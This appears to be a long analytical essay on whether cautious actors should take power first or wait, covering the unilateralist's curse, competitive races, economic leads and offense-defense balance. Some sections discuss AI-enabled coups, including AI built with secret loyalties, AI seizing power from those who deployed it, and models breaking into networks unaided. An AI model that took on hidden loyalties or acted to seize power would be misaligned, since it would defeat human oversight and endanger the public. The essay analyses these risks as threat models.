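Several groups may be able to act alone, and only one of them has to make a mistake. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Suppose that seizing power would be wrong, and that ten groups each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it justified. The chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent.

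The three philosophers recommend that a group in this position take into account that others with similar evidence have decided not to act. If two of the ten had to agree before anyone acted, the chance of a wrongful seizure would fall to about 26 percent. If three had to agree, it would be about 7 percent.

Defenders of taking power first can say that very few groups will ever be capable of it. If only one is, the chance of a mistake is 10 percent. The groups may also tend to make the same mistakes, because they read the same arguments and talk to the same people, which would bring the figure below 65 percent too. Requiring agreement makes a justified seizure less likely. If each of ten groups had only a 20 percent chance of recognizing that seizure was justified, requiring three to agree would cut the chance that anyone acted from about 89 percent to 32 percent.

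A more basic difficulty is that every faction, whether communist, nationalist or religious, can believe that it would use power best and that its rivals would misuse it. In an essay on trust and control, Carlsmith describes how far such distrust can go. Some people who worry about AI think that a powerful agent with slightly wrong values would make the future worthless. But people's values differ too, and might differ more after long reflection. Anyone who takes the worry to its limit should therefore distrust everyone else with power, and even their own future self, who might change their mind after reading a book.

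Carlsmith doesn't accept that cautious actors should take power first. He points out that people have always lived together without sharing exactly the same values. They rely partly on checks and balances, so that their safety doesn't depend on what any one person would do with absolute power. He thinks actors with good values need enough power to protect those values, but don't need to rule.

Defenders reply that an argument can be sound for one group even if others misuse it. They argue that unscrupulous factions will try to take power anyway, so a cautious group that refuses on principle may disarm only itself. This reply is most persuasive if rivals would act the same way whatever the cautious group did. But if Critch is right that a plan to seize power makes competitors more frightened and more reckless, the plan would help create the danger the cautious group wants to prevent.

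### Whether the trustees would give power back

A group that holds power in trust has a commitment problem of its own. It may sincerely promise to give up control, but nobody can make it keep that promise once it is too powerful to challenge. Bostrom notes that a badly run state today may fall behind its competitors, lose its people to emigration or face intervention from outside. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures.

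AI may also make it easier for a few people to take power and keep it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, published in April 2025. They think the likeliest plotters are leaders of advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that even established democracies are at risk. They identify three ways AI could help:

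- Institutional leaders could replace people with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems, which others would find hard to detect.
- A few people could get exclusive access to AI that is better than any human expert at weapons development, strategy or hacking.

*AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators today depend on soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders. Those people can refuse, or insist that a leader keep a promise to step down. A trustee with a fully automated army would face no such pressure, even if it started with good intentions.

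The trustees might also lose power to their own AI. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who attempt a coup with AI have to trust it to seize power for them, and can't easily use other humans to keep it under control. If the AI has its own goals, they will have done most of the work of seizing power for it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also warns that using advanced AI to gain a decisive advantage may be fundamentally flawed, because the systems will probably have their own goals.

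Soares is more hopeful about the people involved. He thinks any group able to align a powerful AI would have to be unusually competent and sane, and that such people tend to see why they shouldn't lock in their own views. He also says that every serious alignment researcher he knows of is trying to avoid doing so. That is some evidence about the researchers, but they may not end up in charge. Company executives or government officials could take over the project, and the prospect of so much power may attract people who want to keep it.

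For a rough comparison, suppose that in the earlier example of two plans, worth 1 and 0, a seizure of power has a 70 percent chance of success, and the trustees then have a 70 percent chance of giving power back to a society that chooses correctly 90 percent of the time. If every other outcome is worth nothing and the delay again reduces the value by 1 percent, seizing power is worth 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.44. Ordinary competition was worth 0.80 because it had a 90 percent chance of keeping control of the decision. If that chance were only 30 percent, competition would be worth about 0.27, and seizing power would look much better. The argument is therefore strongest for people already convinced that cautious actors will lose by every other route.

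Before anyone gets that far, developers could demonstrate dangerous capabilities to outsiders, as Critch suggests, submit to inspection, or support emergency powers that several governments control jointly. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most capable models with several stakeholders. They also want governments to oversee the projects more closely and buy critical AI systems from more than one provider. If these measures worked, they would stop a well-meaning trustee as well as a tyrant, so a cautious group that supported them would be giving up its own chance to take power first.

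## How much is lost by waiting

A cautious actor that declines to seize power still has to decide how long to wait. Suppose it is considering an irreversible plan that is equally likely to be worth +100 or −80. Acting now has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 10. If the actor waits, it will learn the plan's value and can go ahead only if the plan is good, so waiting has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50.

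Now suppose a rival might act first, which would leave the cautious actor at −20. If *p* is the chance that the choice is still open when the answer arrives, waiting is worth 50*p* − 20(1 − *p*). That is more than 10 only if *p* is above 3/7, or about 43 percent.

How long the actor can wait depends on how likely the rival is to move in a given year. If the chance is 20 percent a year, *p* falls below 43 percent in less than four years. At 5 percent a year it takes about 16 years, and at 1 percent about 84. Ord's long reflection might last centuries, so it would need rivals who almost never move.

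The threshold depends heavily on how bad it is to come second. If the rival's move left the cautious actor at 0, waiting would be better whenever *p* was above 20 percent. If it left the actor at −100, *p* would have to be above 73 percent. The threshold also depends on how reliable the inquiry is. If waiting gave the right answer only 80 percent of the time, it would be worth 32 instead of 50, and the original threshold would rise from 43 to 58 percent.

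### How rivals make firms less patient

Economists call the right to invest later a real option. A firm with no rivals should usually wait until a project is worth much more than it costs, because investing gives up the chance to learn more first. Steven Grenadier, a finance professor at Stanford, showed in 2002 that competition can remove most of the value of waiting. In his model, several firms share a market, and each firm's expansion lowers the price they all receive. As a result, the firms invest almost as soon as they expect to break even.

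Gorno and Iachan (2019), in *Competitive Real Options Under Private Information*, study a harsher race, in which the first firm to enter takes the whole market. Each firm sees how its own product is coming along but not how its rival's is. Let *μ* be the average yearly improvement in the product's expected profit, *σ* the volatility of that improvement, *r* the firm's discount rate and *λ* the yearly rate at which it expects a rival to beat it. In the simplest version, the firm should enter once its expected profit, after the cost of entry, reaches

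*σ*² / (√(*μ*² + 2*σ*²(*r* + *λ*)) − *μ*).

The formula adds *λ* to *r*, so a firm that fears a rival behaves like a firm that cares less about the future. Suppose the product improves by $1 million a year on average, with a volatility of $2 million, and the firm discounts the future at 5 percent. With no rival, it waits until it can make a profit of about $22 million. If it expects a rival to beat it at a rate of 12.5 percent a year, it enters when the profit reaches about $7 million.

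In a steady race between two such firms, the highest rate of defeat that either can consistently expect is 12.5 percent, so waiting still has some value. Gorno and Iachan also show that if time passes and the rival hasn't entered, it was probably weaker than the firm feared. A firm that starts with a known advantage makes its opponents hurry at first, but they have less reason to hurry if nobody enters early on.

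In both models, firms know what they want and are only unsure how to get it. Neither model includes what a follower might learn from the pioneer. If the second firm can copy the product and avoid the first firm's mistakes, each may want the other to go first, and both may wait too long. That could also happen with a dangerous technology, if people survive the first accident and can learn from it.

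### Picking fruit before it ripens

Foraging animals face a simpler version of the problem. Suppose a fruit gains one unit of food value each day until day 10, when it is ripe and worth 10. An animal with the tree to itself waits until then. But if another animal has a 20 percent chance of taking the fruit each night, waiting from day *t* to the next is worthwhile only if 0.8 × (*t* + 1) is greater than *t*. The animal therefore picks the fruit on day 4, when it is worth 4.

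If the animals can all watch one another, even day 4 may be too late. Each wants to pick just before the others, so the picking date moves earlier until the fruit is barely worth the climb. If climbing the tree takes 2 units of energy, someone picks the fruit on day 2 and gains nothing. The group loses the 8 units a patient animal would have gained.

In the model, nobody owns the fruit or can guard it, and picking is irreversible. Secure ownership would remove the problem, but owners who can't keep thieves out also pick early. Most vanilla growers in Madagascar who harvest too soon blame theft, according to Ecofin Agency. They then need 7 to 8 kilograms of green pods to make a kilogram of prepared vanilla, instead of the usual 4 to 5. Euronews (2018) reported that an early harvest the year before had cut the beans' content of vanillin, which gives vanilla its flavour, from 1.8 percent to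 1 percent. Some foreign buyers sent their shipments back.

Animals may also rush when there is no need to. *Social influences on delayed gratification in New Caledonian crows and Eurasian jays* gave birds a choice between poor food at once and better food after a delay. All five jays reliably waited when alone, but none did with another bird present, even one that was not a competitor. The six crows almost always waited, with or without another bird present. A few birds are weak evidence about governments, but the jays show that the mere presence of others can make waiting harder.

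### Why a larger economy might keep pulling ahead

Losing the first move matters much less if the leader's advantage soon fades. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, August 2025), Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, considers whether it would fade. He looks for ways a country could come to produce nearly everything without attacking anyone, and he calls his conclusions tentative.

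His first argument depends on superexponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. If two countries grow at the same constant rate, the ratio between them never changes. But if machines can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more workers, and those workers produce more output. A larger economy may then grow faster than a smaller one. A simple equation for this is

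d*Y*/d*t* = 0.1*Y*²,

where *Y* is the size of the economy and the left side is how fast it is increasing. An economy of size 2 starts out growing at 20 percent per period, and an economy of size 1 at 10 percent.

| Period | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 67% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 69% |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 73% |
| 3 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 78% |
| 4 | 10.0 | 1.7 | 86% |

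The smaller economy follows the same path five periods later. It reaches size 2 in period 5, but by then the equation gives the larger economy infinite output. Infinite output is impossible, so something has to slow growth before period 5.

Davidson gives a more realistic example. A country whose economy is 50 percent larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead if both grow at 3 percent. Suppose both follow the same accelerating path until output doubles every two years. The leader is still 14 years ahead, but output now doubles seven times in 14 years, so its economy is 128 times the size of its rival's. He thinks factories and machines might eventually double in weeks, though he notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

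How much is lost by a short wait therefore depends heavily on the doubling time. Davidson imagines a company with $1 trillion of equipment and nine months before it loses its monopoly on the best AI. If its equipment doubled every month, it would end up with $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If it doubled once a year, which was his original guess for the period just after AGI, the company would have about $1.7 trillion. He thinks it's unlikely that a company could outgrow the world, but more plausible than it sounds.

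### What trade and copying do to a lead

Countries trade, so their growth depends on the size of their trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading and the rest of the world kept trading together, the rest would outgrow it. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to go alone without being outgrown.

Davidson thinks one country could come to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's would raise the American share to about 72 percent. The United States and its main allies already produce slightly more than half. But the British precedent is not very encouraging for anyone hoping to dominate this way, because the rise took four centuries and Britain's share peaked far below half.

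No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on specialized firms in several countries, so a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. Davidson doesn't find this objection convincing. If output doubled every year, a leader could recover from such a loss in less than two years, and it could avoid much of the loss by withdrawing from trade gradually.

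He takes copying more seriously. Japan and China both grew faster than the United States for long periods by adopting technology that already existed. Rivals can take apart a robot or train their own AI on another AI's answers. American AI companies would also want to sell to foreign manufacturers, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. German companies might then build the new robots in Germany.

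To prevent this, the American government would have to ban many profitable sales. The country would be poorer for a while in exchange for a larger share of the future economy. Davidson doubts that a democracy would do this just to outgrow other democracies. He thinks it more likely that a small group would do it after a coup, or that an alliance would do it to try to outgrow authoritarian countries.

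Members of such an alliance would also have to worry about being left behind next. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the remaining 51 can do the same to the other 25. Anyone who foresees this has a reason not to form the alliance. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could overcome this fear, and that a single country would not have the problem because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

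### Kokotajlo's replies

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Davidson that copying would be much too slow because people leak secrets, spy and take products apart at human speed. If AI made the leader's progress 100 times faster, rivals would finish copying a product long after it was obsolete. Spying would also become harder, because very few humans would know the important secrets.

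Davidson answered that rivals would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying at least as much as invention. Kokotajlo was picturing rivals six months behind, with much weaker AI. Davidson accepted that during very rapid progress, such a lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who were also smarter and thought four times as fast. But he expected software improvements to run out eventually, so that other countries could catch up in AI while the slower work of building factories would take years more. Kokotajlo thinks the leader would build so quickly that by then it would already have more than half of the world's useful industry.

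They also disagreed about bottlenecks. ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that chip manufacturers can't easily replace. Davidson thinks the company could demand a large share of the profits, or wait a few months and deal with the leader's rival. Kokotajlo expects a superintelligent AI to get around this by hiring away ASML's staff or paying its suppliers to help build similar machines. He thinks this would take less than six months, and Davidson thinks it would take longer.

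An earlier correction by Kokotajlo supports Davidson's side. In 2019 he had argued that a lead of between four months and three years could be decisive if AI brought about something like a much faster industrial revolution. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he admitted that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A company with 30 ideas that its rival lacks is three years ahead if the rival gains 10 ideas a year, but less than four months ahead once the rival gains 100 a year.

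Kokotajlo compares this to two cars joining a highway three seconds apart. If each relies on its own engine, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. If a strong wind pushes both cars, the time between them shrinks. The wind represents ideas that are available to everyone.

Kokotajlo's correction is compatible with his replies to Davidson, because those replies are about a leader that makes most of its own progress. The correction may also matter less than it seems. When a reader asked whether victory depends on the size of the lead in ideas, regardless of how much time that lead represents, Kokotajlo said it might. He still thinks that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have a large enough advantage to take over.

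### When a follower has to respond

A cautious country could wait and react only if a rival began to pull away. *Decisive Economic Advantage* presents 4,000 simulations in which a leader and a follower compete in AI research, AI deployment and computing hardware. In 40 to 60 percent of them, depending on the assumptions, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still growing. AI that speeds up its own improvement contributed to 96 percent of those cases. In most of the remaining 4 percent, the leader kept reinvesting its income in hardware.

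The simulations tested what happens if the follower responds once it notices the gap. Early, weak responses worked better than late, strong ones. When the leader was already five times as rich as the follower, slowing the leader's research and restricting its hardware still prevented a runaway lead in more than 90 percent of the cases driven by reinvestment, but in only 12 percent of those driven by self-improving AI.

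These percentages describe the range of assumptions in the model and are not forecasts. The model also has only two blocs, so the follower has no allies to turn to. But the model still weakens the idea that a cautious actor can safely wait for proof that it is falling behind.

### Limits to growth and unclaimed resources

Growth can't keep accelerating forever. When the leader reaches the limits of what technology can do, others can catch up, and its share of the world economy will fall again. An actor that had only fallen behind could then recover its lost share.

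Davidson's second argument is that a leader could prevent this by taking resources that nobody owns, above all the sunlight that misses Earth. Suppose a country reaches 90 percent of world output because its technology is temporarily better, and then takes 90 percent of the solar system's resources. If it can hold them, it will still have 90 percent after other countries' technology catches up. Its temporary lead would then have become permanent, even though it never took more than its share of world output.

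Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take more than 60 percent of the solar system. *Space races* gives some reason to think it could. If two groups race to settle the universe and can see each other's resources, the richer group shuts the other out completely. But in the same analysis, leaving as soon as possible is not always the best strategy, because a group can sometimes do better by expanding slowly nearby first to gather resources for faster and more distant journeys later.

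It is also unclear how soon any of this will matter. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* thinks that whoever first starts building a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun would have a high chance of gaining a decisive advantage, and that this is probably only 10 to 35 years away. Another commenter asks whether anything about space itself favours the first to arrive, or whether the advantage comes from the same growth that would let a country dominate on Earth.

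### What delay costs if everyone waits

The loss is very different if nobody moves. In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in settling our local group of galaxy clusters loses the potential for at least 100 trillion human lives. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. Lowering that risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

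By Ord's figures, about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, and the expansion of the universe puts one part in five billion of them, or about four galaxies, out of reach each year. A delay of 50 years would lose some 200 galaxies, or one part in 100 million, and even MacAskill's 10,000 years of debate would lose only two parts in a million. Christiano likewise argues that delays of decades hardly change how much of the universe people can eventually reach.

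Waiting might even let settlers reach more places. A probe that travels at half the speed of light takes two billion years to cover a billion light-years, if we ignore the expansion of the universe. If another thousand years of research made the probe faster by more than one part in two million, it would arrive earlier than one launched today. A civilization that could decide for everyone would keep improving its probes until another year of research saved less than a year of travel. If there were rivals, however, they might claim the destination with an earlier probe before the better one arrived.

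These figures measure only the loss to the distant future. About 60 million people die each year, and some of them might have lived much longer if medical technology had advanced faster. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now could reasonably regard a 50-year delay as a disaster, even if it put few galaxies out of reach.

### Waiting together and waiting alone

Suppose two equal powers have economies that could double every year. If both delay expansion for five years, each still has half, and the reachable universe has shrunk by one part in a billion. If only one waits, its rival's economy grows to 32 times the size of its own, and its share falls from 50 percent to 3. If the rival then divides up space in proportion to wealth and manages to keep what it takes, that loss could be permanent. At today's growth rates, with output doubling about every 30 years, the power that waited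 would still have about 47 percent.

A very large loss therefore requires fast growth, little copying and a way to make the lead last. If any of these is missing, the loss from waiting alone may be limited. Losing influence also doesn't necessarily mean losing value, since the rival might use its resources well or share them.

If both powers are unsure of their values, they have good reason to wait together. Suppose each faces the choice between +100 and −80 described earlier. If both wait, each can expect 50. If one acts alone, it can expect 10 and the other −20. Neither has reason to act first unless it fears that the other will. If acting is worth 10 whatever the other does, each should wait as long as it thinks the other is more than 43 percent likely to wait too.

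Rivals could make waiting safer by letting each other see what they are doing. Kokotajlo, who thinks that even a lead of a few months could be decisive, takes this approach in "AI 2040", a plan he co-wrote and discussed on a Lawfare podcast. "AI 2040" proposes that the United States and China delay superintelligence together and be highly transparent about their AI research, so that neither feels it has to race.

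Transparency is less useful against an actor sure of its values. If a government is certain that its plan is worth 100, it expects to learn nothing by waiting. Finding out that its rival has paused won't persuade it to pause as well, and may encourage it to go faster. It would need another reason to hold back, such as a share of the gains or the threat of penalties.

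## Whether restrained actors can defend what they hold

A cautious actor whose rivals refuse to wait may still be safe if they can't take what it already has. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, worked out when states have this kind of safety. He was writing about armies and missiles, but much of his reasoning applies to any group that wants others to leave it alone.

One starting point is the offense-defense balance, which is how easy it is to take territory compared with holding it. Jervis divides this into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. The second is whether it is better to strike first or wait to be attacked. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, keep only the first question and compare the cost of the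 forces an attacker needs with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If overcoming $1 million of defenses takes $3 million of attacking forces, the ratio is 3 to 1. Conditions are defense-dominant when taking something costs much more than holding it.

### The security dilemma

Bars on a homeowner's windows don't endanger the neighbors, but many of the things states do to protect themselves make other states less safe. Jervis calls this the security dilemma. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid any coast and cut off any colony. When Germany built a powerful fleet too, Britain insisted that the fleet's only purpose could be to threaten Britain. The Germans knew that the British navy could already cut off their own trade and colonies.

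The dilemma is weaker when a dollar of defense cancels more than a dollar of attack. Suppose it cancels two. If a state spends an extra $100 million on arms, its neighbor can restore its own safety with $50 million. If that alarms the first state, it needs only another $25 million, and spending soon levels off. If instead a dollar of attack cancels two dollars of defense, each response must be twice as large as the one before.

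It also matters whether states can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. Combining the two conditions gives Jervis four cases:

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors. | The dilemma remains, but peaceful states can usually all be fairly secure. |
| **Postures look different** | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Peaceful states get some warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons. |

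Jervis thinks that for most of history, defense has had the advantage but defensive forces have been hard to tell apart from offensive ones. Attackers usually have to cross open ground or storm a wall, and armies that can defend a border can generally also cross it.

A secure state can wait while it is unsure. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could ignore most trouble on the Continent until an aggressor had shown what it wanted. Austria had strong powers on all sides and would have been in serious danger if it had waited that long, so it claimed a right to interfere early in its neighbors' politics. A cautious actor in Austria's position would often have to act before it knew enough.

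Leaders also have to know that defense is strong. Bismarck's quick victories had convinced European governments that attackers win, so in 1914 each side hurried to move first. Trenches and machine guns then produced four years of deadlock. Jervis argues that if governments had understood the weapons they already had, both Germany and France could have made themselves secure by fortifying their borders.

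### What a strong defense leaves unprotected

If defense is strong enough, a group can ignore its competitors, so in Assadi's account not everyone needs to agree. A community that owned 5 percent of the world's resources, and could defend them against anyone, could take as long as it liked to decide what to do with them.

But the restrained group would have no claim on the other 95 percent. Suppose two groups hold ten star systems each and another 80 are empty. One group pauses to think, and the other settles all 80. A strong defense guarantees that the first group keeps its ten, but also that nobody can take the 80 from the second. Jervis describes something similar on the Western Front, where Germany occupied part of France early on and strong defensive positions then made it very hard for Britain and France to push the Germans out. How much this helps a group that seizes territory depends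 on how fast it can fortify it. If good defenses take years to build, the rightful owner has time to counterattack.

Defenses strong enough to protect a cautious society from invasion would also protect a cruel one, and its neighbors could not stop it from locking in its values forever.

The Andamanese, Assadi's example of a people who escaped competition with farmers, show the same limits. Distance protected only their islands, while farmers took most of the good land on the continents. That protection also depended on outsiders' technology. Britain set up a permanent penal colony on the islands in 1858, and disease and violence killed most of the Great Andamanese. The people of North Sentinel Island still live by foraging. They drive visitors away, but Indian law also forbids anyone to approach, so they now rely partly on the restraint of a far stronger power.

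Shulman proposed that a group could compete first and live by its own values later. The group would have to give up consumption now for the sake of a distant future, and Assadi is unsure that people would do so. He is also unsure whether technology will end up favoring defense.

### Why more investment can help attackers, then defenders

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask how the balance between attack and defense changes when both sides spend more, a question that bears directly on a future of very fast growth. Their first example is a border wall. If a country can afford to wall off only half of its border, attackers go around the wall. If both sides double their spending, the wall covers the whole border, and the attackers are worse off despite spending twice as much.

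Their model of software flaws shows both phases. A system contains *N* flaws that nobody has discovered. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each searching at random and independently of the other. The defender repairs what it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. On average there are

*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

of these. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

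| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender each put little effort into searching for flaws, they mostly find different ones, so more searching gives the attacker more to exploit. As both search more, the defender eventually finds nearly all the flaws and leaves the attacker little to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of armies attacking a defended border.

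The formula also applies when a cautious group has a much richer rival. If the group finds eight of its ten flaws, the rival can use at most two, however much it spends, but if the group finds only two, the rival can use up to eight. In this model, then, a group can safely grow more slowly than its rivals as long as it spends enough to cover its own weak points. The border model has a similar threshold. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's example, attackers need twice the defender's strength at the point of attack, and only a limited number of troops can usefully fight in one place. A defender that stations half that number at every point can hold off an army of any size.

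The models leave out a lot. In the software example, nobody adds new flaws during the search, but real programmers add them all the time. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-term effect of automated flaw-finding ambiguous. Defenders benefit if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws. In the long run, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to come out well ahead if defensive tools can find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

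### AI and cyberattacks in late 2026

Some models can now find and exploit security flaws by themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes a test on the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. The network had stronger security controls than the institute's earlier ones, and its designers had not planted a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first success by any model against a small, weakly defended network.

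The conditions favored the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power.

The institute measured only attack, so its result does not settle the balance between attack and defense. It shows that breaking into a fairly secure network has become cheap, but not what would have happened if the network's owners had first spent $50, or $5,000, on having the same model look for flaws. Even if they had found all the flaws, they would still have needed time to repair them. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula leaves out that delay because it treats a flaw as useless to an attacker as soon as the defender finds it.

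Evidence from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is mixed on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. In September, Martin (2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, with no comparable rise in attacks. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, still expected attacks to grow, because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. In early November the agency's head, Richard Horne, said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, though none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026,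 *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model roughly predicts a burst of successful attacks followed by a safer period, but a few months of rising attacks would look the same if attackers had gained a lasting advantage. Whether the advantage lasts matters more to some cautious actors than to others. A state with insecure computers may lose secrets and money but keep its land, while a group that followed Christiano's plan, and left machines to earn its money and fight its wars while it reflected, could lose everything through one serious flaw.

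### Deterrence without defense

Some states are safe even though they can't stop an attack. No country can shoot down every missile in a large nuclear strike, but some can make sure that the attacker is destroyed in return. This deterrence depends on second-strike forces, which are weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could be used to retaliate.

Jervis argues that second-strike forces have much the same effect as a dominant defense. Two rivals can both have them, which was not true during the American nuclear monopoly. Neither then gains by shooting first, and neither has to match every weapon the other builds. Deterring a direct attack was also cheap. When Jervis wrote, the United States spent less than 1 percent of its national product on it.

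His best example is the missile submarine. One side's submarine missiles are of little use for finding and sinking the other's submarines, so each side can build as many as it likes without threatening the other's ability to retaliate. Under deterrence, the usual labels of offense and defense are reversed. A shield over a country's cities is threatening, because a state that could protect its own people could attack without fear of retaliation. That concern was one reason for the treaty that limited missile defenses.

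Deterrence has the same gap as defense, probably a wider one. A threat to destroy a rival's cities is believable as a response to an attack on one's own country or closest allies. Jervis doubts that a state could use such a threat to force a rival out of a position the rival already holds, unless the state's own vital interests were at stake. So a nuclear power could protect its homeland this way, but hardly anyone would believe it would start a nuclear war over a rival's mines on an asteroid.

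A cautious actor may also struggle to make the threat credible. It has to convince others that it would kill millions of people even after deterrence had failed. And the rival has to care about what it would lose. A government that wants its country to survive can be deterred, but an actor with locust-like values might accept enormous losses if enough of its copies survived elsewhere.

### Defense in space

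Jervis remarked that international anarchy would be much less of a problem if all states were self-sufficient islands. Star systems come close to that. The nearest star to the Sun is more than four light-years away, so invaders would have to bring what they needed, while defenders could draw on the energy of a whole star. Invaders who wanted to take the system intact would also have to carry the means to slow down on arrival.

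An attacker that wanted only to destroy would have an easier time. At 99 percent of the speed of light, a one-kilogram projectile carries as much energy as about 130 megatons of TNT, more than twice the largest nuclear explosion. Speed also shortens the warning, because light from a launch ten light-years away would arrive only about five weeks before the projectile. At half the speed of light, the defenders would have ten years. Defenders could scatter dust in the projectile's path, since a collision at such speeds is just as violent for the projectile, or live in many small habitats that kept moving. It is hard to say who would win, because nobody has built any of these weapons or defenses.

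Carlsmith often meets people who are confident that space warfare favors defense, and their confidence surprises him. If they are wrong, a small part of its resources would not be enough to protect a peaceful civilization from locust-like neighbors. It would have to keep building weapons for as long as its neighbors did, with no hope of a treaty.

The commenter who thinks defense is about 80 percent likely to be dominant in space offers no calculation for the figure, and would still want serious precautions while the answer is uncertain. The estimate also covers only whether settlers can keep what they have. In the earlier example, a power that paused for five years while its rival's economy doubled every year was left with 3 percent of their combined wealth. If it entered space with a 3 percent share, even a perfect defense would preserve only that much, and an 80 percent chance of holding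 on would give it an expected share of about 2.4 percent. A power that entered with half and faced the same odds could expect 40 percent. For an actor worried about its share of the future, the race to settle space may therefore matter more than the fighting afterwards.

Assadi cites Ord's calculation that in tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will have carried groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing can travel between them. This will protect whoever is living in each group by then from outsiders, but not from neighbors within the same group.

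Some weapons might be impossible to defend against. The commenter on Carlsmith's talk raises vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which a small region of space drops into a lower-energy state and the change spreads outward at almost the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. Physicists don't know whether anyone could trigger it. If someone could, an actor with very few resources might destroy every civilization within range. The victims would have almost no warning, because the destruction would arrive just after the light from it. Only the most distant galaxies would be safe, because the expansion of space would carry them away faster than the destruction could follow.

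The commenter's remedy is policing everywhere, but defenses strong enough to keep outsiders out would also stop anyone from inspecting a settlement that is working on such a weapon. If 1,000 independent settlements each had a 0.1 percent chance of ever setting one off, the chance that at least one of them would do so is about 63 percent. Cautious actors who expected to be safe behind their own borders might therefore have to agree on inspections before they spread out.

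### Whether people can make technology favor defense

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed deliberately shifting the balance toward defense by speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines, air filtration and secure software. He called this "d/acc", for "defensive acceleration", though the *d* can also stand for "decentralized" or "democratic". He argued that freedom survives more easily where defense is strong, and gave mountainous Switzerland as an example.

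The proposal should appeal to cautious actors because it does not require anyone to take power first, and people who disagree completely about values can all want clean air and computers that are hard to hack. But it does little about rivals who grow faster or claim what nobody owns, and it may be too slow. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin took seriously the possibility that superintelligent AI would arrive before the defenses were ready. He suggested having the ability, as a last resort, to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. This would need the kind of coordination that defensive technology was supposed to make unnecessary.

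The most common objection is that many tools serve both attack and defense, and Jervis offers plenty of evidence for it. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover its advancing troops, even though such missiles seem purely defensive because they have to wait for enemy planes to come to them. In 1936 the German foreign minister expected that once Germany fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could no longer come to their aid. Software that finds flaws is at least as ambiguous, because defenders and attackers run the same search.

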